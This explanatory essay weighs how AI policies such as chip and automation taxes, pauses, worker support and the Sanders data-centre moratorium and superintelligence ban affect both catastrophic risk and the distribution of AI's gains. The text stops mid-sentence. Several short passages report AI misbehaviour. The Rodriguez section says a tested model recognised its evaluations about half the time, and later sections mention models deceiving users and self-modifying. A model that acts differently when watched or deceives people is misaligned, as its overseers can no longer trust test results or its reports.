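# AI safety and economic policy: which measures serve both goals

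## The two sets of goals and how one policy can affect both

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has two main aims. One is to lower catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm from AI through misuse or through systems that escape human control. The other concerns who receives the income and wealth that AI creates and who bears its costs. Legislators, economists and campaigners have proposed measures that might serve both aims, including pauses on AI development, taxes on chips, AI services and automation, liability rules, public ownership of AI companies, help for displaced workers, competition rules and reporting duties. Most of the proposals now under consideration are American bills from 2026.

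A policy can also advance one goal but set back the other. For instance, a tax high enough to stop a dangerous activity brings in no money for workers who have lost their jobs.

### What each side wants

People who work on AI safety worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They want companies to release fewer dangerous models, leave time for testing, and build systems that people can correct or switch off. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of why time alone may not be enough. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its Astra model. The testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. They told OpenAI that they could not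 say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, because a company loses customers, investors and researchers to a rival with every week of delay, so no company wants to slow down first.

Safety advocates therefore seek legislation. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists demands that might win votes from both American parties: better protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can copy), mandatory incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protections, and "kill switches".

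The most visible economic demand is protection for workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several bills from 2026, including one from Senator Ron Wyden that would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, if unemployment reached 8.5%. Economists have not yet seen major displacement from AI, so these bills are largely precautions.

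A less visible demand is for a lasting tax base. A tax base is what is taxed, such as wages, chips or profits, and rich countries rely heavily on wages. If a government takes 30% of all wages and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) is 60%, the tax yields 18% of national income. If the labour share falls to 20%, the same tax yields 6%, probably just when more people need support. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proves more generally that as capital's share of income approaches one, the most that any labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero.

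The remaining economic worry is extreme concentration of wealth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) observe in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone has exactly one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for public stock. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated, because frontier models cost so much to train that a handful of firms dominate. If income shifts from work to capital and AI, more of it will come from the sources that are least evenly spread.

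Both of these economic studies hold the safety problem fixed. Growiec and colleagues draw their main conclusions for a world in which advanced AI is "human-aligned", meaning roughly that it does what people want. Korinek and Lockwood set existential risk aside in a footnote. This is reasonable in economics, but it means neither study can show that the taxes it favours make AI safer.

### Why a catastrophe is an externality and a lost job usually is not

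One standard economic reason for governments to interfere with prices is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the common example of pollution. A factory counts its own costs but ignores those of the people nearby, so it produces too much. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters according to the harm they do to others. This corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, makes the factory count its neighbours' loss as one of its own costs.

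Catastrophic risk fits this definition well. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it still expects to profit from the release. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point without numbers, writing that private firms capture the gains from frontier AI while the rest of society and future generations share the risk. They add that fear of catastrophe is harmful even if nothing goes wrong. This is a weaker argument for a safety policy, since a publicity campaign could reduce the fear without reducing the danger.

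The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that private bargains can sometimes resolve an externality. In this case, the people at risk would pay developers to be careful. Helbling explains that such bargains require clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. They are unlikely to work here because billions of people are affected, some of them not yet born, and developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

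A job lost to a cheaper competitor is a different case. Suppose a translator charges 100 for a piece of work and could earn 80 doing something else in the same time. A client switches to software that costs 10 to run. The translator loses 20 and the client gains 90. The translator's loss is real, but it comes through the market price, and the client gains more than the translator loses. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and in standard theory it does not make the market inefficient. With pollution, the gain may be smaller than the loss. The factory may save 20 by doing 90 of damage, because nobody in the transaction has to compare the two.

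The standard result depends on the translator finding that other work. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour "is not itself an externality" but argue that doing so on a large scale can have spillovers. If AI devalues the same skill in many occupations at once, workers cannot escape by changing jobs. Governments lose payroll taxes and pay more in benefits, and the firm that automated bears neither cost. The size of these spillovers is an empirical question. Without them, the case for helping displaced workers rests on fairness and insurance against bad luck, which are good reasons to give people money but not obviously reasons to make the software more expensive.

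### Four routes from one measure to both goals

A measure can affect both safety and distribution by changing the pace of AI, changing the kinds of AI that companies build, raising money, or shifting who makes decisions. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers under four similar headings: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts.

Slower progress would give testers more time to examine new models and workers more time to retrain or retire, but it would also delay any benefits of the new models. Safety depends mostly on how fast companies build more powerful models, while jobs also depend on how fast employers adopt existing ones. Rodriguez points out that if more powerful systems were halted, businesses would still use today's systems and find new uses for them. A frontier pause might therefore improve safety considerably but do much less for a call-centre worker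 whose job current models can already do.

Governments can also influence the kind of AI that companies build. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, human work keeps a substantial share of income as long as AI remains a tool that needs people. Once AI can do every essential task alone, the share of income going to physical capital, such as chips and robots, rises towards 100%. A tool that needs a person also keeps someone in a position to notice mistakes, so the two goals overlap here. But such a tool can still be dangerous, because it may help a poisoner as well as a chemist.

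A government can't spend the same money on both safety inspectors and unemployment benefits. If it funds the benefits from AI profits, it also loses revenue whenever its regulators slow the industry down, which gives it a reason not to slow it.

Finally, a measure can change who has a say in AI development, for instance by giving the public voting shares or requiring a licence before a company trains a large model. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* describes a market in which only a handful of companies have the resources to compete. Spreading that power more widely would serve the goal of fair distribution, but it could worsen the competitive pressure Rodriguez describes if it led more companies to race at the frontier.

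### Correcting, redistributing and paying for oversight

Taxes show the difficulty most clearly, because one tax can work through several of these routes. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes for taxing AI: correcting harmful activity by putting a price on it, redistributing gains and costs, and funding oversight, such as audits and incident reporting. They argue that a tax corrects harmful activity better when its base is closer to that activity, while a base closer to profits or revenue is better suited to redistribution or oversight. A tax on unusually high profits would reach the firms that gain most from large models, but it would charge a careful firm and a reckless one the same if their profits were equal. Unless the law reserves the proceeds for inspectors or displaced workers, the government could spend them on something else.

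At a given rate, a tax raises less revenue the more it reduces the taxed activity. Suppose buyers purchase 100 units of some activity at a price of 10. The government imposes a tax of 5 per unit and sellers pass it on in full, so the price rises by 50%. If demand falls by 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, it falls by 10%, and the tax raises 450 from the remaining 90 units. If demand falls by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price, it falls by 75%, and the tax raises 125 from the remaining 25 units.

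The table extends the example to other tax rates, assuming that demand goes on responding in a straight line.

| Tax per unit | Demand falls 0.2% per 1% | Demand falls 1.5% per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 93 units, revenue 311 | 50 units, revenue 167 |
| 5 | 90 units, revenue 450 | 25 units, revenue 125 |
| 6.67 | 87 units, revenue 578 | 0 units, revenue 0 |

In the right-hand column, both goals gain as the tax rises to 3.33. Beyond that, further cuts in the activity reduce government revenue. The straight line exaggerates the contrast somewhat. If each successive 1% rise in price instead cut the remaining demand by 1.5%, a tax of 5 would leave about 54 units and raise about 272. The less responsive market would still raise much more, 461 on the same assumption.

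Pigou's tax can, in principle, serve both sets of goals. If each unit does 5 of harm, the correct tax is 5 per unit, and if 90 units remain, the tax raises 450, which equals the harm they still do. That may be acceptable when a smokestack dirties nearby laundry, since the money could pay for the washing, but it is much less reassuring when the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before, which is especially concerning where payment cannot undo the harm. Setting the rate is also hard, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of such a disaster.

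Korinek and Lockwood also conclude that taxes on externalities can improve efficiency but "can raise only limited revenue". For revenue, they put more weight on broad taxes on consumption and on economic rents, where governments can identify them. A rent is a return above what an investor needs to make the investment. In theory, a government can tax away much of it without discouraging anything, which makes the tax attractive for distribution but useless as a deterrent.

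### Who pays, and where the activity goes

The calculation assumed that buyers bear the whole tax. In practice, buyers and sellers may share it, regardless of who is legally required to pay, and this split is called the tax's incidence. Suppose sellers in the responsive market can raise the price by only 2 and must absorb the other 3. Demand then falls by 30%, leaving 70 units and revenue of 350. The companies bear more of the tax, which those who want to spread AI's gains would like, but much more of the activity continues than if buyers bore it all. Faivre and Cen note that a corrective tax often works by raising prices for customers. Those higher prices can also hurt small businesses and poorer users.

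The calculation also left out leakage, the movement of a taxed or regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply. If 50 of the 75 units that disappeared had moved abroad instead of stopping, the world would still have 75 units, and the government would still collect 125. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, the Center for AI Safety predicts that if some American states block data centres, companies will build them in other states, and that under a national ban they will build in other countries. Such a move at least spares the original neighbours the noise and the strain on their water supply. It may do nothing for safety, because a catastrophe could spread beyond the country where the model was trained. The Center adds that companies can improve models through better algorithms, without more computing power, and concludes that preventing a catastrophe may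 require rules on the development process itself.

### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen analyzed how a government can pursue several goals at once by treating economic policy as a set of equations. The equations contain targets (the results the government wants) and instruments (the things it can set, such as tax rates). A government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as independent targets to hit every target exactly. In Tinbergen's account, a policy with too few instruments is inconsistent, and one with more instruments than targets is indeterminate because more than one combination will work.

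Suppose a government wants to cut the activity in the responsive market to 25 units and raise 450 in revenue. A tax of 5 achieves the cut but raises only 125, and no rate of this tax can raise more than 167. The government needs a second instrument, perhaps a tax on profits elsewhere in the economy, to raise the remaining 325.

In symbols, let $R$ be the reduction in risk, $M$ the money raised, and $x$ and $y$ the settings of two instruments. For small changes,

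$$R = ax + by, \qquad M = cx + dy.$$

The government can choose $R$ and $M$ separately only if its two instruments are independent, meaning that $ad - bc$ is not zero. Two taxes that affect risk and revenue in the same proportions count as one instrument. A tax on AI chips and a tax on renting time on those chips might come close to that.

The rule allows each instrument to affect several targets, as most do, so no instrument has to be reserved for a single goal. One measure can also improve both safety and distribution, as any tax below 3.33 did in the example. Fewer instruments may be enough when the targets are minimums or maximums rather than exact values. If the government would settle for at most 60 units and at least 150 in revenue, a single tax of 3 meets both targets because it leaves 55 units and raises 165.

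Under the rule, one tax rate cannot deliver both a chosen level of safety and a chosen budget for displaced workers, except by luck. Even two instruments may fail if the government cannot adjust them freely. If Congress caps one of the taxes below the rate needed to meet the targets, legislators must find another instrument or give up one of the targets.

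## What slowing AI costs and what it buys

Pauses, taxes on computing power and licensing rules all work partly by slowing AI down. This delays the gains from AI, mainly higher incomes and better medicine. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe, because people either use less of a dangerous technology or use the extra time to make it safer. Economists have tried to weigh the gains against the risk. The highest chance of human extinction they would accept ranges from above 90% to zero, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

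### A rule for when to stop

The simplest model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Society chooses how many years, $T$, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate $g$, which Jones sets at 10%, about five times the usual American rate. Each year also carries a chance $\delta$ that the AI kills everyone. After $T$ years, consumption has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity's chance of having survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. Survivors keep the higher consumption forever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so $T$ in effect measures how intensively society uses the AI.

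Let $u(c)$ be the wellbeing (economists say utility) that a person gets from consumption $c$, with death counting as zero. Society wants to make $e^{-\delta T}u(c_0e^{gT})$ as large as possible. Running the AI slightly longer loses $\delta u(c)$ through the added risk and gains $g\,c\,u'(c)$ through growth, where $u'(c)$ is the value of one more unit of consumption. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

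$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A standard American estimate for the value of a 40-year-old's life, with 40 years left, is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Society should therefore start only if the growth rate is more than six times the annual risk. With 10% growth, the risk must be below about 1.7% a year.

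As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable and an extra unit of consumption less so, until the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose $\gamma = 2$, annual growth is 10% and the annual risk of extinction is 1%. Utility is then $\bar{u} - 1/c$, for a constant $\bar{u}$, and the value of a year of life is $\bar{u}c - 1$. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth 6, $\bar{u}$ must be 7. Society should stop when the value of a year of life equals the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10. Solving $7c - 1 = 10$ gives $c = 11/7$, or 57% more consumption than today. Reaching that level takes 4.5 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about 4.4%.

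With $\gamma = 1$, the same calculation gives 40 years of AI, a 55-fold rise in consumption and a 33% chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 3$, it gives 2.4 years and about 2%. The results differ so much because at $\gamma = 2$ wellbeing can never exceed 7 and people today are already at 6, so even unlimited wealth could add only a sixth. At $\gamma = 1$ wellbeing has no upper limit, so enough extra consumption can make up for almost any risk.

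If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate is only five times the risk and society should never start using AI, whether $\gamma$ is 1, 2 or 3. Nobody knows the true risk, and Jones describes both figures as "completely made up". Yet at $\gamma = 1$, doubling the figure changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion while assuming faster growth, potentially 20% to 30% a year once AI can do all work. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay heavily to reduce the danger and might forgo the technology if some danger remained. This result changes only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay a good deal for safety.

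### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds AI's potential medical benefits. It treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI delivers.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
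|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2 or more, doubling life expectancy is worth far more than infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing extra consumption can add, while extra years of life keep adding more. Concern for future generations, usually cited as a reason for caution, can then justify taking more risk. In the infinite-consumption case with a curvature of 2, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% without the medical gains. With them, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too.

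These figures assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, and Jones accepts that their view could justify more caution. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer while society waits. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added safety progress during a pause, along with growth from sources other than AI. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

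### Paying for safety directly

Slowing AI is only one way to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

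How much to spend then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can cut that risk by at most half, and a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

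Jones has no measured value for the effectiveness of safety spending, so the paper also reports 10 million runs with different assumptions. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending can remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. It is zero when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, no spending is worthwhile if the initial risk is 0.1%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that it is not possible to say exactly what the right number is.

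The same valuation gives a rough ceiling for the cost of a slowdown. Slowing AI would be worth up to $100,000 per American, in lost income or other costs, if it removed one percentage point of risk, and at most $1,000 if it removed a hundredth of a point.

### Waiting in order to learn

All of these calculations take the size of the danger as given, but much of the benefit of extra time is the chance to learn how large the danger is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

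In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the harm is between one and five times an industry's output. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40. An industry should switch to the new technology once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster, so those where a disaster would do the least harm should switch first. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the paper's formula implies that the first industry should wait about 18 years and the last a little over 40.

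If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when things go wrong, and its distant benefits are so large that a few years' delay reduces them very little. This result holds only where the potential harm exceeds the technology's output. For less harmful uses, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

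Private firms adopt the technology too fast in this model because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation while the damage to democracy falls on everyone else. In one illustration, firms treat a harm of four times output as if it were twice output, and a harm of nine times output as if it were three times. For the slower-growing technology, the formula then gives about 31 years until the last firm switches, instead of 43. A tax on using the technology could correct this if its rate in each industry matched the harm that firms ignore. A single rate for all industries would delay everyone but could not change the order in which they switch. If the most harmful uses are also the most attractive to firms, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning those uses and leaving the rest alone.

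The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it. In the model, evidence is assumed to arrive at the same speed however many industries adopt AI, and the paper acknowledges that early experiments might be worthwhile if this assumption is wrong. Slower adoption also does little to prevent harm from an AI system that escapes its developer's control before anyone else uses it.

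That second danger depends on the pace of development, and in theory extra time can either reduce or increase it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose systems pose some danger every month they exist. If the lab's computing power is fixed, a pause in which nobody learns anything adds months of exposure. If computing power keeps growing, the lab catches up afterwards and spends less time at the later, more dangerous stages. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard but avoids 0.201 later. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total. Even the early pause could raise it if catching up quickly is disproportionately dangerous.

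### Who gets the extra income

Jones's calculations, like those of Acemoglu and Lensman, use a representative person who receives an average share of everything. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on fast growth because extra income matters more to them, but this assumes that they would get some of that income.

The following example is an extension of Jones's second model and does not appear in either of Jones's papers. It keeps a curvature of 2 but lets each person's income grow at a different rate after AI arrives. Future wellbeing counts for 1% less each year, and the person has a 1% chance of dying each year, so the two together reduce its weight by 2% a year. For someone with average consumption whose income grows at rate $g$, expected lifetime wellbeing is

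$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + g}.$$

Without AI, $g$ is 2% and the total is 325. If AI raises $g$ to 10%, the total is 341.7. The gamble is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below $1 - 325/341.7$, or 4.9%, as in Jones's table. If this person's income grows at only 4%, the total is 333.3 and the limit drops to 2.5%. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Own income growth with AI | Average consumption | Half the average | Average consumption, death rate halved |
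|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 27.5% |
| 2%, as without AI | 0% | 0% | 25.8% |
| 1% | Worse off even with no risk | Worse off even with no risk | 23.8% |

People whose incomes don't grow faster because of AI should accept no risk for the sake of growth, however much GDP rises. Being poor roughly doubles the risk a person should accept, but only if they share in the gains. The owners of AI companies, who stand to gain most, can therefore rationally favour a pace of AI development that their employees should reject, even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is.

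Better medicine raises the extinction risk people would accept from AI much more than extra income does. A person who gets no extra income would still accept a 25.8% chance of extinction if AI halved their annual chance of dying. Free access to new treatments could therefore do more than a cash payment to align people's interests in the pace of AI.

Both kinds of sharing raise the risk that people should be willing to accept, but neither makes AI safer. If a public dividend lifted a worker's income growth from 2% to 4%, the risk acceptable to that worker would rise from zero to 2.5%. This is a reason to share the gains, since more people would get something in return for the danger they face. But redistribution could also weaken support for caution.

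Few economic models include both the danger from AI and the division of income. Growiec and colleagues study redistribution after assuming that AI is aligned, while Growiec and Prettner study extinction from the standpoint of society as a whole. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) comes closer by splitting output between wages and dividends. In its model, each owner takes wages and the shared risk as given and installs AI until the cost of another unit equals the value of the extra dividends. However, the same households own the firms and supply the labour, so no separate class of workers bears the risk without receiving dividends.

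*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) does separate them. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and describes its faults in a preface.) Ordinary households can buy public shares but not the founders' stakes and other private holdings that gain most from AI. In one example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50%. Ordinary households' share of it has a 70% chance of also rising and a 30% chance of halving, which would leave them consuming 25% less than before. Very cautious households would give up 1% of their consumption forever to block the breakthrough. If they could buy the private shares, they would let it go ahead.

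According to Chen's preface, the general result holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk. The example still holds after that correction, but it depends on extreme risk aversion, with a value of 10 on the scale that Jones calls curvature. At 4, the value Chen uses for share prices, the same households would not block AI. The model is therefore better evidence that unequal ownership can produce opposition to AI than that it usually will.

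Chen also shows how government transfers could replace the missing investments. Suppose output rises tenfold but ordinary households' share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so their consumption halves. Transferring the proceeds of a 30% tax on the owners' consumption would raise these households' consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted 27% of the proceeds. This assumes that the government can still tax the owners after wealth has become so concentrated.

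### The people who cannot wait

A common objection to slowing AI is that delay also kills people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would provide medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Anyone trying to maximize their life expectancy should accept up to a 97% chance of extinction, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the current 40. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

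That calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, whereas most proposals to slow AI would only delay it. The daily deaths add up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Allowing for safety progress, Bostrom finds that the best delay is often a few months or years, ideally after the system exists and researchers can test it. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth.

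Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than others do. They have less to lose, and many will die during a long delay. Populations in poor countries are younger, but not by enough to offset their shorter life expectancy. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster. But Bostrom leaves aside who would receive the benefits. If neither the income nor the treatments reached the poor, they would bear the risk of extinction and gain nothing from moving faster.

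The argument also counts only people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is just one component of a plausible ethics, and not one to endorse on its own. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Being older does not lead everyone to favour speed. Häggström is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will prevent him from reaching 65.

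It may be possible to slow the most dangerous AI systems without losing most of AI's medical benefits. Bostrom accepts that weaker or specialized AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, and that people could then wait much longer for superintelligence, since most of them would still live to see it. Clinical trials would delay the benefits of any new drug, whichever system discovered it. How much a slowdown would set back medicine therefore depends on whether it covers only frontier AI or also the tools that biologists already use.

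## Pauses on data centres and advanced AI

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced two bills in the US Senate that would slow AI development. The first would stop companies from building data centres, the large computer facilities that train and run AI models, until Congress has dealt with AI's dangers, its effect on jobs and the burden on communities near the centres. The second would stop companies from training the most powerful models and addresses only safety.

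### The conditions for building again

The first bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would pause all construction and upgrades of AI data centres, including projects already under way. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes) and have the liquid cooling or high-powered racks typical of AI hardware. The House version followed in June with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

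To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws on three subjects. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking that they are safe and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The gains from AI would have to benefit workers, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public. Finally, new data centres would not be allowed to raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them.

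The moratorium is meant to force Congress to pass other laws that provide for testing models and paying workers. The moratorium itself includes neither measure. Companies can now keep building while Congress argues about regulation. Under the moratorium they would have to wait, so firms that now lobby against new rules would have a reason to lobby for them.

But the conditions would not stop a future Congress from ending the moratorium, however dangerous AI still was, because no Congress can bind a later one. Some of the conditions may also be impossible to meet in full. For example, a law can pay for retraining, but it can hardly ensure that AI never displaces anyone. And because the bill requires all the conditions to be met, a Congress that agreed on safety testing but not on sharing wealth would have to keep the moratorium or drop the wealth-sharing condition.

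### What a construction halt slows

Existing data centres would keep running, so the halt would have little effect at first and more as time passed. Suppose that each year a company doubles its computing power and better algorithms let it do three times as much with the same computers. Its effective capacity then grows sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If construction stops but the algorithms keep improving, capacity still grows ninefold in two years. The company would otherwise have reached that point after about 15 months, so a two-year halt delays it by about nine months. The delay would be longer if researchers need more computers to find better algorithms, and shorter if the company could install newer chips in its existing buildings. The bill bans upgrades but does not define them, so it is unclear whether replacing a broken chip with a faster one would count.

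The company could also protect its frontier research by taking computing power away from customers. If it splits its computers evenly between training and serving customers, cutting the customers' share by 40% would let it increase training by 40%. Prices for AI services would then rise, and employers would adopt them more slowly. A construction halt might therefore do more for workers whose jobs today's models threaten than for safety, at least in its first year or two. A pause on frontier models would have roughly the opposite effect.

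Scarcity would also enrich the owners of existing data centres. The local restrictions that voters approved in November 2026 may already be having this effect. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites early market commentary that working sites are becoming more valuable and may command higher rents because they face less new competition. If demand for computing time grows by 20% while supply stays fixed, and buyers cut their use by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, the price must rise by about 44% to match demand to supply. If running costs stay the same, the owners keep the whole increase as economic rent. Many of those owners are the large technology companies whose wealth the bill's sponsors want to share. The moratorium contains no tax to recover the extra money AI customers would pay, so the owners would keep it until Congress passed one.

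Construction workers would lose out immediately, because the bill stops half-finished projects as well as planned ones. It provides for prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labour agreements (contracts that set the terms of work for a whole building project) after the moratorium, but nothing for these workers in the meantime. Towns would also lose the potential benefits of data centres, which include new infrastructure and property tax revenue, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

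### The export condition

When one place refuses a data centre, the developer often tries another. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. Companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI plans to do with a gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates.

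The moratorium bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI "that destroys the planet". Foreign owners could keep using hardware they already had, but could not transfer it to another user in the same country for AI work.

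Probably no country would qualify on the day the bill took effect, because even the United States would not yet have the required laws. Britain and Japan would lose access to American hardware along with China. The ban would be most effective where buyers have no good substitute for American chips, and it would give Chinese chipmakers new customers elsewhere.

Here the bill's two goals conflict. A country's laws must be comparable on every condition, including those on sharing wealth and union jobs. A government might test AI models more strictly than the United States does and still fail because it has no rule about project labour agreements. The Commerce Department could read "comparable" generously, but a condition limited to safety would be easier for other countries to meet and more likely to spread.

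### Banning superintelligence

The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, applies directly to AI models. Sanders introduced it in September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The bill does not cover who should receive AI's profits. To address that, Sanders has proposed a separate tax on AI companies' stock, and Casar has proposed a tax on tokens.

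Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, a system had to exceed human abilities in most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow its other skills are.

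The proposed ban would also cover some less capable systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the "precursor" abilities that would bring a system under the ban, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. The deception criterion is the hardest to apply. Current models sometimes mislead users, so a strict reading could cover products already on sale.

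The temporary pause uses a simpler test. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the new department would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, the ban on modification would also stop companies from repairing faulty models, but the department would presumably allow some repairs, since it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

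That threshold helps to explain why a construction halt is a weak substitute for a pause on training. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they reach 10²⁵ operations in

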